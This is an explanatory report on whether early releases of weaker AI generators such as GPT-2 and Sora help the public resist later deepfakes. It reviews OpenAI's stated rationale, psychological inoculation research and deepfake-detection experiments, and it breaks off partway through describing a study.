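# Does early exposure to weaker synthetic media build public resilience to stronger AI deception?

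## What is the claim that weak fakes prepare people for strong ones?

Synthetic media means images, audio, video or text that a generative AI model, called the generator, has produced or altered. GPT-2, a text generator that the American company OpenAI announced in February 2019, learned to predict the next word across 8 million web pages and could continue a prompt coherently for a page or more, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI's video generator, Sora, starts from something that looks like static and removes the noise over many steps until a clip emerges, according to the company's *Sora System Card*.

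A deepfake is synthetic media that passes as a genuine record of a person or event. In autumn 2025, OpenAI launched a Sora app built on the stronger Sora 2. KQED's *Deepfake Videos Just Got More Realistic…and More Dangerous* cites a viral clip from the launch that showed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, shoplifting in a department store. WBUR (2025) mentioned a rock-climbing corgi and children carrying guns in school.

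Generators leave flaws in their output, which researchers call artifacts. GPT-2 repeated itself, changed topic abruptly and sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Later generators tend to leave fewer flaws, so early fakes are easier to recognize. Some developers argue that if the public gets used to imperfect fakes now, it will cope better with more convincing ones later.

Two release practices apply this idea. In a staged release, a developer publishes weaker versions of a model, or gives narrower access to it, before the full version. OpenAI did this with GPT-2, publishing four sizes from smallest to largest over nine months. Iterative deployment is a broader policy of releasing each model generation to the public as it comes, so that society can adjust step by step. OpenAI's essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* argues that a gradual transition lets people and institutions experience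 the benefits and downsides of AI for themselves, and work out what they want from it, while the stakes are still fairly low.

### What OpenAI staff have said

OpenAI made an early version of this argument in its first GPT-2 post, writing that the public would "need to become more skeptical of text they find online". Nine months later, when the largest version came out, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) wrote in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that they hoped the delay had given researchers a chance to reduce the risk of misuse and the general public "time to adapt", since readers would now do well to "mistrust everything they read a little more".

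In May 2023, Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that Photoshop fooled people for a while, but then they "pretty quickly developed an understanding that images might be photoshopped". He said AI images would be like that "on steroids", according to Gizmodo's *Altman Says AI’s Effect on Society Could Be Like Photoshop ‘On Steroids’*.

OpenAI gave this argument as an explicit reason to release Sora. It opened the first version to paying ChatGPT users in December 2024 "to give society time to explore its possibilities and co-develop norms and safeguards", according to a statement quoted in Axios' *With OpenAI's Sora, the AI video flood is here* (2024). In October 2025, about a week after the Sora 2 app appeared, Altman went further in an interview with the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). In a16z's transcript, *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, he says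 it is important to "give society a taste of what's coming", because the world will very soon have to deal with video models "that can deepfake anyone" and society will have to go through "some adjustment". He argues that technology and society have to evolve together and that "you can't just drop the thing at the end".

Bill Peebles, who led the Sora team, made the same case on a podcast, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Sora 2 Team*. He said OpenAI wanted to "co-evolve society with the technology" and to avoid "dropping bombshells on the world" after each research breakthrough. He compared Sora 2 to GPT-3.5, the language model behind the original ChatGPT, in that it was good enough for mass use and much stronger versions would follow. He said OpenAI released it at that stage to make the world aware of what was possible and to start settling the "rules of the road" for a more distant product, in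 which digital copies of people do tasks and report back.

The policy still stands. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, writes that "society needs to contend with each successive level of AI capability".

In 2019, OpenAI held back its strongest model to give the public time to adapt, but by 2024 releasing the model immediately was supposed to serve that purpose. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* attributes its caution over GPT-2 to an older view that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden jump. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at the company and a co-author of the GPT-2 report, publicly disagreed. As Nolan (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, Brundage called the GPT-2 launch "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at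 each step. In 2026, Altman took a position between the two, calling the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but saying it led the company to iterative deployment.

These people speak of awareness, adjustment, norms and mistrust, but none says outright that watching today's fakes will make anyone better at spotting tomorrow's. OpenAI also uses iterative deployment to study real misuse and give people useful tools, so the policy could be sensible even if nobody learned anything from weak fakes. But "time to adapt" has to mean that people end up better protected than they would otherwise have been, and researchers can test that.

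### Seven things that have to be true

For an early release to protect people against later deception, seven premises have to hold.

First, people have to find out that what they saw was fake. Inside the Sora app this was easy, because everything in the feed was synthetic. Outside it, OpenAI relied on a visible moving watermark and on provenance data, a record of the file's origin that travels with each download. Someone who sees a copy with neither isn't told that it is synthetic. Even early fakes could convince people. In August 2019 OpenAI reported a study by Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2 articles credible, against 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better samples, so the model alone would have done worse. Still, readers who believe a fake article learn nothing from the exposure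 until somebody tells them it was fake. They can recognize an obvious fake without that help, but it teaches them mostly about bad fakes.

Second, the encounter has to teach them something. Psychologists try to do this deliberately through psychological inoculation, which combines a warning with a weakened example of manipulation and its refutation. A model release by itself provides mere exposure, meaning that people encounter fakes without a warning, an explanation or feedback on whether they judged correctly, though journalists or teachers may add these. A follow-up study by Kreps and McCain, which Solaiman and colleagues summarize, gives some reason to doubt that mere exposure is enough. Many participants explained away the inaccuracies in GPT-2's articles, and those who did notice errors or missing sources still based their credibility ratings on how plausible the story was. Solaiman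 and colleagues took this as a reason to invest in educating the public, which is different from exposing people to more such articles.

Third, what people learn has to improve their discernment, which is the ability to tell fake material from genuine, where mistakes about either kind count. General suspicion is a greater readiness to call anything fake, including genuine material. It is easy to confuse with discernment because both increase the number of fakes people catch. In its 2019 statements, OpenAI asked for more skepticism of text and a little more mistrust of everything, which, read literally, is general suspicion.

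Fourth, the lesson has to apply to stronger fakes. Researchers call this transfer, meaning that people improve on material, generators or tactics that the training did not include. Transfer should be easiest when each model differs only slightly from the last. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best with frequent releases and minor changes between them, but he was not convinced that OpenAI's systems would fit that pattern. In the GPT-2 report, automatic detectors trained on output from the larger versions also did well on the smaller ones, but training on the smaller versions hurt performance on the larger. A staged release shows the public the smaller versions first, which was the worse order for the detectors. People may learn more general lessons than a program does, so this result shows only that transfer from weaker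 to stronger fakes cannot be assumed.

Fifth, the lesson has to last until the stronger fakes arrive. Retention is the share of an initial gain that remains after a given time. OpenAI left about three months between the stages of GPT-2's release and nearly ten months between Sora and the Sora 2 app. The next release might act as a booster, restoring a fading effect through repetition, but only for people who notice it.

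Sixth, the exposure has to reach enough people, including the likely targets of deception. The first Sora went to paying subscribers. Axios' *Sora shows tech is still moving fast and breaking things* (2025) noted that the Sora 2 app topped Apple's download chart while video generation was still by invitation only. Early users of a new AI product choose to use it, and someone who has spent an evening making deepfakes of friends is probably not the typical target of voice-cloning fraud. However, Rohan Sahai, who led the Sora product team, said on the Sequoia podcast that the users were far more varied in age and interests than the online AI crowd the team had expected. Clips also spread well beyond the app, though viewers are less likely to know where a clip came from the further it spreads.

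Seventh, the gain has to be worth it. Judging that takes two comparisons, and people who defend early release usually make only the first, which is with the harm that the release itself does. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, objected to Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before anyone has fully mitigated them. Developers can answer that somebody else would release a similar model anyway. OpenAI made this point in May 2019, when it judged that many groups could already train a system as capable as its second-smallest GPT-2. But if the fakes are coming regardless, an early release adds less exposure as well as less harm.

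The other comparison is between releasing a model and only showing people examples of what it produces, which a school, a broadcaster or the developer itself can do. OpenAI came close to this in May 2019, when it published a large set of outputs from all four sizes of GPT-2, including the two it was still withholding from the public, partly to help train people to detect synthetic text. Its preview page for the first Sora showed sample clips while only testers and a group of artists had access, and said this was partly to give the public a sense of coming capabilities. If demonstrations like these teach people as much as a release does, public learning is a weak reason to release a model.

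### Telling discernment from suspicion

The third premise needs some arithmetic, because training can appear to work when it hasn't. Suppose people judge a set of clips, half of them fake. Before training, they label 60% of the fakes and 30% of the genuine clips as fake. After training, they label 75% of the fakes and 45% of the genuine clips as fake.

Before training, people were right about 60% of the fakes and 70% of the genuine clips, an average of 65%. Afterwards they are right about 75% of the fakes and 55% of the genuine clips, so the average is still 65%. A headline could truthfully report that detection of fakes has gone up by 15 points, but false accusations have gone up by 15 points too.

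Psychologists separate the two effects with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"), or sensitivity. The idea is that every clip gives the viewer some impression of fakeness, weak or strong. Fakes give stronger impressions on average, but the two sets overlap, each spread out in a bell curve of the same width. The viewer picks a threshold and calls everything above it fake. General suspicion lowers the threshold. Discernment moves the two curves apart, and d′ is the distance between their peaks in standard deviations. The formula is

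d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

where hits are the share of fakes that people call fake, and false alarms the share of genuine items that they call fake. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve: z(50%) is 0, larger shares give positive numbers and smaller shares negative ones. Before training, d′ = 0.253 − (−0.524), or 0.78. After training, d′ = 0.674 − (−0.126), or 0.80. The curves have barely moved. The threshold has dropped by about 0.4 standard deviations.

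| | Fakes called fake | Genuine items called fake | Accuracy | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| After training that mostly adds suspicion | 75% | 45% | 65% | 0.80 |
| After training that adds discernment | 75% | 30% | 72.5% | 1.20 |

The last row shows what a real improvement would look like with the same gain on fakes. The second and third rows would look the same in an experiment that tests people only on fakes.

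The even split between fake and genuine clips also makes the suspicious group look more accurate than it would be if fakes were rarer. Suppose that only 40 of every 1,000 items a person sees are fake. After the training in the second row, people catch 30 of those fakes instead of 24, but they also wrongly dismiss 144 more genuine items, and their accuracy falls from about 70% to about 56%. Whether the training is still worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Hanging up on a real call from the bank wastes a few minutes, while someone who believes a cloned voice can lose their savings, so it may be sensible to be quicker to suspect phone calls. With news footage, the same habit means disbelieving a lot of genuine material.

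### Resilience without spotting fakes

People can also be resilient in ways that d′ on a set of clips does not measure. They might check who posted a video and whether anyone else reports the event, without looking for artifacts. Solaiman and colleagues expected this kind of evidence to matter more over time. In the limit, they wrote, generated text would match the statistical pattern of human writing, and detection methods that rely only on content would stop working. Metadata, such as an account's behavior or posting speed, would remain useful.

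Resisting persuasion is another separate skill. PetaPixel's *DALL-E Boss Expects AI Will be Like Photoshop on ‘Steroids’* (2023) reported that Altman, in the 2023 hearing, named the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade, including through "one on one interactive disinformation", as one of the greatest areas of concern. The Photoshop comparison doesn't help much here. A chatbot can argue a voter out of an opinion without pretending to be human or showing a false picture, so the voter may have nothing to detect.

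In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI now defines "AI resilience" more broadly still, as the organizations, systems and individuals that could help society anticipate, withstand, adapt to and recover from disruptions that AI causes. It compares them to the seatbelts that societies added to cars. By that definition, an early release might build resilience through institutions, for example by prompting a newsroom to set up a verification desk or a bank to stop accepting a voice as proof of identity. Such measures can protect people who have never seen a deepfake, and they don't fade as memory does. But they are harder to attribute to a release, because a bank can also change its rules after a private demonstration.

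## How does psychological inoculation work, and does it work on deepfakes?

Psychological inoculation tries to do deliberately what some developers hope an early model release will do by itself. In an inoculation experiment, a psychologist chooses a weak example of deception and explains it to participants. If weak fakes didn't protect people even under those conditions, there would be little reason to expect a model release to protect them.

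The American psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the early 1960s. In *The Effectiveness of Supportive and Refutational Defenses in Immunizing and Restoring Beliefs* (1961), he assumed that people protect their beliefs mainly by avoiding arguments against them. This leaves them confident but easy to persuade once they have to listen to a strong counterargument. McGuire compared them to someone raised in a germ-free environment, and he compared his remedy to an injection of weakened virus.

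To test this, he needed beliefs that nearly everyone held and almost nobody had heard attacked. He called them cultural truisms and found them in health advice, such as brushing your teeth after every meal or having a chest X-ray every year. At least three quarters of the students he surveyed chose the highest point on a 15-point agreement scale, according to *Resistance to Persuasion*, Vinson's (1978) master's thesis reviewing the early experiments.

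People who hold such a belief lack both the motivation to defend it and practice in doing so. Learning that the belief is open to attack creates a sense of threat, which motivates them to defend it. A weakened counterargument and its refutation then give them practice and arguments they can use. In another early paper, McGuire wrote that the counterargument should be one that "stimulates—without overcoming" a person's defenses.

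The objections in McGuire's inoculation texts were weak mainly because they were brief and came with an answer. Each text was about 600 words long. The opening paragraph said that the belief was obviously true but that people occasionally made misguided attacks on it, and named two. One objection to yearly check-ups, for instance, was that they would swamp medical facilities. The rest of the text refuted both objections in detail. The later attack could use the same objections, developed at length with what looked like factual evidence. An early deepfake, by contrast, is weak because it is badly made, and it comes with no answer unless somebody adds one.

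### The early experiments

McGuire and Papageorgis published the founding experiment in 1961, comparing refutation with reassurance. In one session, students worked through some truisms with objections and refutations, and others with supporting arguments only. Two days later they read strong attacks on those truisms.

Vinson reports that belief averaged 12.62 on the 15-point scale without any attack. An attack lowered the average to 6.64 among unprepared students, just below the middle of the scale. Students who had seen only supporting arguments before the attack ended at 7.39, which was not significantly better. Those who had seen objections refuted ended at about 10.2, so the refutations prevented roughly 60% of the drop.

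Before the attack, the supporting arguments had looked like the better treatment, because students who received only those arguments averaged 14.34, the highest score in the experiment. McGuire called this the "paper tiger" effect. People's confidence right after the lesson was a poor predictor of how well they would resist later, and the same problem recurs in the deepfake studies.

The original report lacks the statistics needed to calculate the exact size of the effect. *Sixty Years Later* (Fransen, Mollen and colleagues, 2023) therefore repeated the experiment with 679 students at Dutch universities, using an old truism about antibiotics and a new one about investing in education. The attack came two to seven days after the treatment. Belief fell by 2.22 points among students with no preparation, by 2.40 after supporting arguments and by 1.40 after inoculation. Inoculation worked again,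 but prevented only a little over a third of the drop in belief. For antibiotics alone, the inoculated students did not do significantly better than the unprepared ones.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Banas and Rains, which pooled 54 cases, found an average effect about as large as the one Fransen and colleagues later measured. Psychologists usually express such effects as Cohen's d (not the same as d′), which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Inoculation increased resistance by about 0.4 compared with no treatment, and by about 0.2 compared with supporting arguments. Banas and Rains did not find that a greater sense of threat led to significantly more resistance, which fits poorly with the theory's emphasis on threat.

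It is less clear whether the protection extends to objections that were not refuted in advance. In the 1961 study of 168 Illinois students mentioned above, McGuire compared attacks that reused the refuted objections with attacks that raised new ones, all in a single two-hour session. Belief was 12.44 without an attack and 9.94 after an attack on unprepared students. With refutation alone, belief was 12.16 when the attack reused the same objections and 9.96 when the objections were new, about the same as with no preparation. Adding supporting arguments to the refutation raised belief after new objections to about 11.2.

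In another experiment that Vinson describes, McGuire left a week between the lesson and the attack, and refuting objections other than those in the attack did help: belief ended at 8.70, compared with 5.73 for unprepared students. McGuire thought that people who had learned their belief was vulnerable used the week to collect their own arguments. If so, inoculation works partly through what people do afterward. Banas and Rains pooled the later studies as well and found that refuting the same objections and refuting different ones were equally effective.

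### From refuting claims to teaching techniques

Refuting each false claim separately is slow and requires knowing the claim in advance. Researchers have therefore moved toward teaching people about the techniques that many false claims share, such as scapegoating. *Technique-Based Inoculation Against Real-World Misinformation* (2022) calls the older approach issue-based and the newer one technique-based. The study recruited its 2,188 participants through Bad News, an online game in which players pose as fake news producers and use manipulation techniques to win followers.

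A game like this is an active inoculation because players produce something themselves, whereas reading a text or watching a video is passive. McGuire and Papageorgis had already tried both types, asking some students to write their own defenses. Foster (1968), in *The Effects of Type of Communication Issue and Initial Opinion Strength*, reports that about half of those students who wrote without an outline produced one defensive argument or none. Judging by the published averages, writing and reading worked about equally well. Fransen and colleagues used only reading in their replication.

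Fransen and colleagues also doubt that technique teaching is inoculation in McGuire's sense. McGuire's treatment strengthened a belief that people already held about a particular topic. Technique teaching helps people recognize that a message is manipulative, but they may still be influenced by it. The objection is reasonable, though it concerns what technique teaching protects against more than whether it has any effect.

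*Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of the technique approach. The researchers worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five animated videos of about 90 seconds, each on one technique. Each video warned viewers that somebody might try to manipulate them, explained what was wrong with the technique and showed harmless examples, some from television comedy. The control group watched a video about freezer burn.

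Across six experiments, 6,464 Americans then rated ten invented social media posts. On average, half the posts used the technique and half were neutral posts on similar subjects. The researchers scored the difference between people's ratings of the two kinds, so becoming more suspicious of every post would not raise someone's score. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d.

| Technique in the video | Recognizing the technique | Judging trustworthiness | Willingness to share |
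|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional language | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Emotional language, repeated a year later | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| Incoherent arguments | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.10* |
| False dichotomies | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Scapegoating | 0.28 | 0.10* | 0.11* |
| Personal attacks | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

\* Not statistically significant.

The effects shrink from left to right. People got clearly better at recognizing whether a post used the technique, which the video had prepared them to do. They improved less at judging which posts to trust, and least at choosing what to share. These effects were all measured within minutes of watching. The researchers designed the posts to be manipulative, but not necessarily false.

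### The YouTube field test

For their seventh study, Roozenbeek and colleagues ran two of the videos, on emotional language and false dichotomies, as advertisements on YouTube. Over 15 days, YouTube showed them to about 5.4 million adults in the United States who had recently watched political or news videos. Viewers could skip the ad after five seconds, according to the University of Cambridge's *Social media experiment reveals potential to 'inoculate' millions of users against misinformation*. Most did, and only 967,347 people, about 18%, watched for 30 seconds or more, at a cost of about five cents each.

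Within a day, YouTube offered a random 30% of those viewers a single question. Each person saw a sentence, such as one that presented better education and fighting street crime as the only two options, and was asked which technique it contained, with four possible answers. A comparison group who had not seen a video got the same questions. 22,632 people answered, split almost evenly between the two groups. The typical viewer answered about 18 hours after the ad.

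Viewers of the ads recognized the technique about 5% more often. Cohen's h, which measures the gap between two percentages, was 0.09, equivalent to four or five percentage points when about half the answers are right. Before the study, the researchers had set 0.10 as the smallest effect they would consider interesting, so the result fell just short. The effect was 0.13 for the false-dichotomy video but only 0.05 for the emotional-language video.

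The result looks better against Google's usual benchmark, since YouTube ads typically raise brand awareness by no more than 1% in surveys of this size, according to the University of Cambridge. A measurable effect from one skippable ad, most of a day after viewing, is impressive. Sander van der Linden, one of the researchers, called the result proof that inoculation can readily scale to hundreds of millions of users.

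But one question can't show much. Every test sentence contained a technique, so the study could not measure how often viewers would see a technique in a sentence that had none. Someone who had just watched an ad about false dichotomies might also choose "false dichotomy" because the phrase was familiar. The comparison was not fully random either, because people in the treated group had chosen to watch at least 30 seconds of an ad about manipulation and may already have been more interested in the subject or better at it. Answering was also voluntary, and if YouTube offered the question to 30% of the viewers, only about 4% of them answered.

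For the argument about early release, the field test is most useful as evidence that a company can reach millions of people with a short lesson, for very little money and without releasing a model. However, the lesson was about bad arguments, and a deepfake doesn't have to contain one.

### Inoculating people against deepfakes

McGuire wanted to protect a belief that people were right to hold. People watching a deepfake usually believe at first that it is genuine, so the treatment instead has to make them give up that belief, without also making them reject genuine recordings.

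Zhang, Kim and Scott (2025), in *Immunizing the Public Against AI-Generated Disinformation*, compared passive and active inoculation against political deepfakes. Participants read a text, played a game or received no inoculation. They then watched a deepfake of Joe Biden or Donald Trump that either supported or contradicted their own attitude on the issue. This gave six groups, one for each combination of preparation and attitude match.

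Inoculation made people more aware of deepfakes, more inclined to debunk them and look for further information, and less likely to find the deepfake they watched credible. These effects are useful, but none of them measures detection. Every group watched a deepfake, so the comparison doesn't test whether the same people would also have found a genuine clip of Biden or Trump less credible. Saying that you intend to check a video is also much easier than checking it.

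Less encouragingly, the experiment also showed that deepfakes contradicting people's attitudes led to greater agreement with the disinformation in them. This fits the doubt Fransen and colleagues raised about technique teaching, because people can apparently find a video less credible and still be swayed by it.

The most direct evidence on detection comes from *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, a preregistered experiment with 297 people. One group watched a video that closely followed McGuire's method. It warned viewers that deepfakes might manipulate them, showed them weakened deepfake misinformation and refuted it. The other group received a control intervention. Both groups then classified ten videos as real or deepfaked.

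The inoculated group was more accurate (d = 0.625), which means the average inoculated person did better than about 73% of the control group. If scores varied about as much as they would among people guessing at random, that is very roughly one more correct answer out of ten. The effect is larger than most of those in the 2022 video experiments, and the task was harder. With a sample of this size, though, the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to about 0.9. Most earlier attempts to improve human detection had failed, so this result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. Participants were also tested straight after the lesson, so later experiments are needed to measure how quickly such a gain fades.

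The researchers asked participants how motivated they were to resist deepfakes and how able they felt to recognize them, and both ratings went up. In a mediation analysis, which checks whether one measured change statistically accounts for another, the feeling of ability accounted for part of the gain in accuracy, but motivation did not. Because the researchers randomly assigned the video and not the feeling, this doesn't establish that feeling able improved accuracy. The more natural explanation is that people who felt capable tried harder or looked more carefully, but people who learned more from the video might also have felt more capable because they noticed they had learned, without that confidence making them more accurate.

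### Warnings and written tips on their own

Other experiments used only part of this treatment. Somoray and Miller (2023), in *Providing detection strategies to improve human detection of deepfakes*, tested ten tips from the MIT Media Lab for spotting artifacts such as overly smooth skin or unnatural facial hair. Newspapers and public agencies often print similar advice.

The 454 participants judged 20 ten-second videos, half of them deepfakes. Those with the list got 61% right, against 60% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance (d = 0.11). The list didn't change their confidence either. The sample was large enough that the list's true benefit is unlikely to be more than about d = 0.3, well short of the 0.625 in the inoculation experiment.

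Some features of the study may have hidden a small benefit. The researchers recruited mainly through Reddit and Facebook, where people posted detection tips in the comments under the advertisement, so some of the control group may have read similar advice. Earlier work had also rated the deepfakes in the test as difficult or very difficult to detect. Alternatively, Somoray and Miller suggest that motivated viewers may already be looking at the things on the list, since people are very good at processing faces. They recommend trying video examples or practice with immediate feedback.

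A warning alone also does little. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes an experiment in which Andrew Lewis and colleagues showed 1,093 people in the UK five short videos of the actor Tom Cruise. All participants first watched a minute of a genuine interview to learn how Cruise looked and spoke. One group then received a short explanation of deepfakes and a warning that at least one of the five videos was fake. Even so, 78.4% of this group failed to identify the fake.

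That figure slightly understates how well people did, because participants could pick more than one video. Among those who picked exactly one, 39% chose the deepfake, about twice the 20% expected from guessing. The warned viewers had some ability, but most still got it wrong, and people were more likely to pick a genuine video than the deepfake. The study doesn't show exactly how much the warning helped, because Lewis and colleagues asked the unwarned groups a different question, whether they had noticed anything unusual. Among those who had unknowingly watched the deepfake, 33% said yes, compared with 34% of those who had seen only genuine videos.

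Motivating people without teaching them has worked no better. Somoray and Miller describe an experiment by Köbis and colleagues (2021), who paid some participants for correct answers and told others about the harm that deepfakes do to society. Neither group became more accurate. *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes* (2025), a two-wave experiment among US residents, compared media literacy interventions, and its title suggests that people need to be taught as well as warned.

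### Which part does the work

In these experiments, the part of the training most likely to have helped is the worked example, in which someone shows viewers a fake and takes it apart in front of them. The control groups also knew to expect fakes. Somoray and Miller told all participants, with or without the list, that exactly half of the videos were deepfakes, and participants had to pass a short check that they had understood this. The list therefore added nothing to a warning that both groups already had. In *Psychological inoculation against deepfakes*, both groups knew by the time of the test that some videos might be fake, because the task was to say which. That knowledge therefore can't explain why one group did better.

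Köbis and colleagues found that extra motivation didn't improve accuracy, and it didn't account for the gain in the inoculation experiment, which leaves the demonstration as the remaining explanation. A demonstration plausibly helps because advice such as "look for unnatural skin" is hard to apply without having seen which kind of smoothness gives a deepfake away.

This still compares different experiments, with different people and fakes of different difficulty. The tips might have worked on easier deepfakes, and the inoculation video might have failed on the harder ones. A better test would give separate groups a warning, a list, an unexplained example, an explained example and the full treatment, then show every group the same clips. The unexplained example would be the most informative for the debate about early release, because it is closest to what people get from a model alone.

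Forewarning may still help in a way that these detection tests can't measure. Each test asks people to find fakes, which puts them on guard. Nobody asks them to do that when a video turns up in a feed, and in the Tom Cruise experiment, unwarned viewers who saw the deepfake were no more likely to report something unusual than those who saw only genuine videos. A lesson that made people stop and wonder whether a video was real could protect them even if it didn't change their test scores. Zhang and colleagues found gains in awareness and information seeking, which hint that inoculation might do this, but they measured what people said shortly after the lesson, not what they did when they came across a deepfake without warning.

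## Does seeing fakes protect people if nobody explains them?

Models are usually released without the explained examples that probably made the inoculation training effective, so the case for early release depends heavily on what people learn from unexplained fakes.

*Fooling the Mind Twice* (Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) sets out two opposing predictions. Seeing fakes repeatedly might work as practice, teaching people which cues give them away. It might also make the fake content familiar, and people believe familiar things more readily.

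### Familiarity and belief

The second prediction rests on the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as truer if they have encountered it before. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) describes the first demonstration, by Hasher and colleagues in 1977. College students rated the validity of 60 statements over three sessions, two weeks apart. They gave higher ratings to statements that were repeated across sessions than to those that appeared only once, whether the statements were true or false. The usual explanation is that people process familiar statements more easily and treat that ease, called fluency, as a sign of truth. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2018 that even a single earlier encounter made misinformation seem more accurate.

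Anyone watching a deepfake has to judge whether the recording is genuine and whether the event in it happened. The illusory truth effect mainly affects the second judgment. Someone might notice that a clip of a politician taking a bribe looks synthetic, forget the clip, and months later find the accusation familiar. Psychologists use the term "source monitoring" for keeping track of where a memory came from. Hashmi and colleagues point out that viewers may remember a video but forget whether it turned out to be fake.

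*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (2023) summarizes the limits of the illusory truth effect. More repetitions strengthen the effect, and a longer gap before the rating weakens it. If people rate a statement's truth when they first see it, that first encounter doesn't raise their later rating. A viewer who asks whether a clip is real the first time it appears may therefore escape the effect, although few people scroll through a feed that way. The effect also requires the same content to come back. A new generator produces many different fakes, so familiarity would build up mainly around viral clips and rumors that many fakes share.

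Early fakes may be slightly less dangerous in this respect than later ones, because visible glitches make a clip harder to process. But *Is Seeing Believing?* (2026) found that deepfake artifacts in faces and voices reduced a video's credibility only slightly, so a flawed fake can still lead viewers to believe a false claim.

### Practice when somebody supplies the answers

Hashmi and colleagues tested the effect of repetition with video on 110 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They judged 40 videos, half of them fake, and learned after each judgment whether the video was real. They judged the same 40 videos again in a new order, then repeated the whole procedure with a second set of 40.

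Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% on the first set and from 59.5% to 68.2% on the second. Nearly all the gain came from catching more fakes, while participants wrongly called about a quarter of the genuine videos fake both times. Sensitivity (d′), calculated roughly from the group averages, rose from 0.7 to just under 1.0 on the first set and from 0.5 to just under 1.0 on the second. Participants therefore got better at telling these fakes from genuine videos and did not just become more suspicious.

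This is still a poor result, because people had already seen the answer to every question and got nearly a third of the videos wrong the second time. They switched to the wrong answer on about one in five of the videos they had first judged correctly. They were also overconfident, rating their confidence at about 77% when they were right about 65% of the time.

The second round used the same videos, so participants may have remembered some of the answers without learning anything they could use on other videos. No group watched the videos twice without feedback, so the experiment can't separate the effect of repetition from the effect of correction. It also can't show whether repetition makes fakes more believable, because Hashmi and colleagues didn't measure familiarity.

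### The same fakes with and without an explanation

Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) made a much more informative comparison in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*. They randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of five short lessons about AI-generated images.

One group read tips on five common kinds of error, such as merged fingers or physically impossible shadows. A second read the same tips alongside deepfakes that illustrated them. A third played a timed game in which they had to find the errors. A fourth, the feedback group, practiced on five real images and five deepfakes and learned after each one whether they had judged it correctly, but nobody told them what to look for. The last group read a paragraph about how image generators work.

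Everyone then judged 15 new images, ten of them deepfakes. Half the deepfakes in the study had gone viral. Two weeks later, participants judged a different set of 15. The researchers later repeated the study with 600 new people, registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance. The d′ values below are again rough calculations from the group averages.

| Lesson | Fakes called fake | Genuine images called genuine | d′ | Fakes called fake two weeks later | Fakes called fake in the repeat study |
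|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 61.3% | 84.0% | 1.28 | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| Written tips | 68.8%* | 83.0% | 1.44 | 68.1% | 79.8%* |
| Tips with example images | 74.3%* | 80.0% | 1.49 | 68.4% | 81.1%* |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 1.30 | 61.5% | 77.7%* |
| Practice with feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 1.26 | 63.6% | 69.2% |
| How generators work | 64.5% | 84.0% | 1.37 | 64.0% | 71.8% |

\* marks a significant difference from the control group at the same point. The tests on genuine images were equivalence tests, which were inconclusive for every lesson in the main study.

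The illustrated tips helped most, with a gain of 13 percentage points on fakes. Written tips alone added 7.5 points, although a similar list had almost no effect in Somoray and Miller's video experiment. Practice with feedback didn't help in either the original study or the repeat. It may have made people overconfident, since the feedback group rated their own ability at 74 out of 100, compared with 68 in the control group, but that difference could be chance.

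In the main study, none of the lessons had a statistically significant effect after two weeks. In the repeat study, people who had seen the illustrated tips still caught 77.5% of the fakes, compared with 68.9% in the control group. The feedback group had improved to 74.9% by then, but the difference from the control group was again not statistically significant.

Geissler and colleagues conclude that their lessons didn't make people more skeptical of genuine images, but their evidence is weaker than that conclusion suggests. In the main study, the illustrated tips lowered measured accuracy on genuine images by four points, and the true loss could have been anything up to about nine. In the repeat study, the loss from the tips was almost zero, but people who had played the game did significantly worse on genuine images.

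For the release argument, the important comparison is between the illustrated tips and the practice with feedback, which used matching deepfakes. People who read what was wrong with the deepfakes improved, while people who learned only that they were fake did not. Even the second group got more help than a social media feed normally gives, because they received an immediate, correct answer after every image.

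The control group provides a small test of exposure without feedback. Its members judged 15 images, and nobody told them which were fake. Two weeks later, they did no better than people who were new to the task. But 15 images is far fewer than someone might see in months of scrolling.

Geissler and colleagues suggest that ten practice images may also have been too few. They cite an experiment by Nightingale and Farid in which people who received feedback while judging 128 images of faces improved, but only to slightly above chance. The practice fakes may also have been too easy. They included people with merged hands and a saucer floating in midair, while some test images had fooled large numbers of people online. Spotting obvious fakes like these, or like early synthetic media, may teach people little about spotting convincing ones.

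### Does feedback make the difference?

Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, tested the effect of feedback. They showed pairs of short texts to 254 native Czech speakers. In each pair, a person had written one text and GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, had written the other, and participants had to pick the human one. Half of them, chosen at random, found out after each of 17 pairs whether they had picked correctly, while the others got their results only at the end. Neither group got advice about what to look for.

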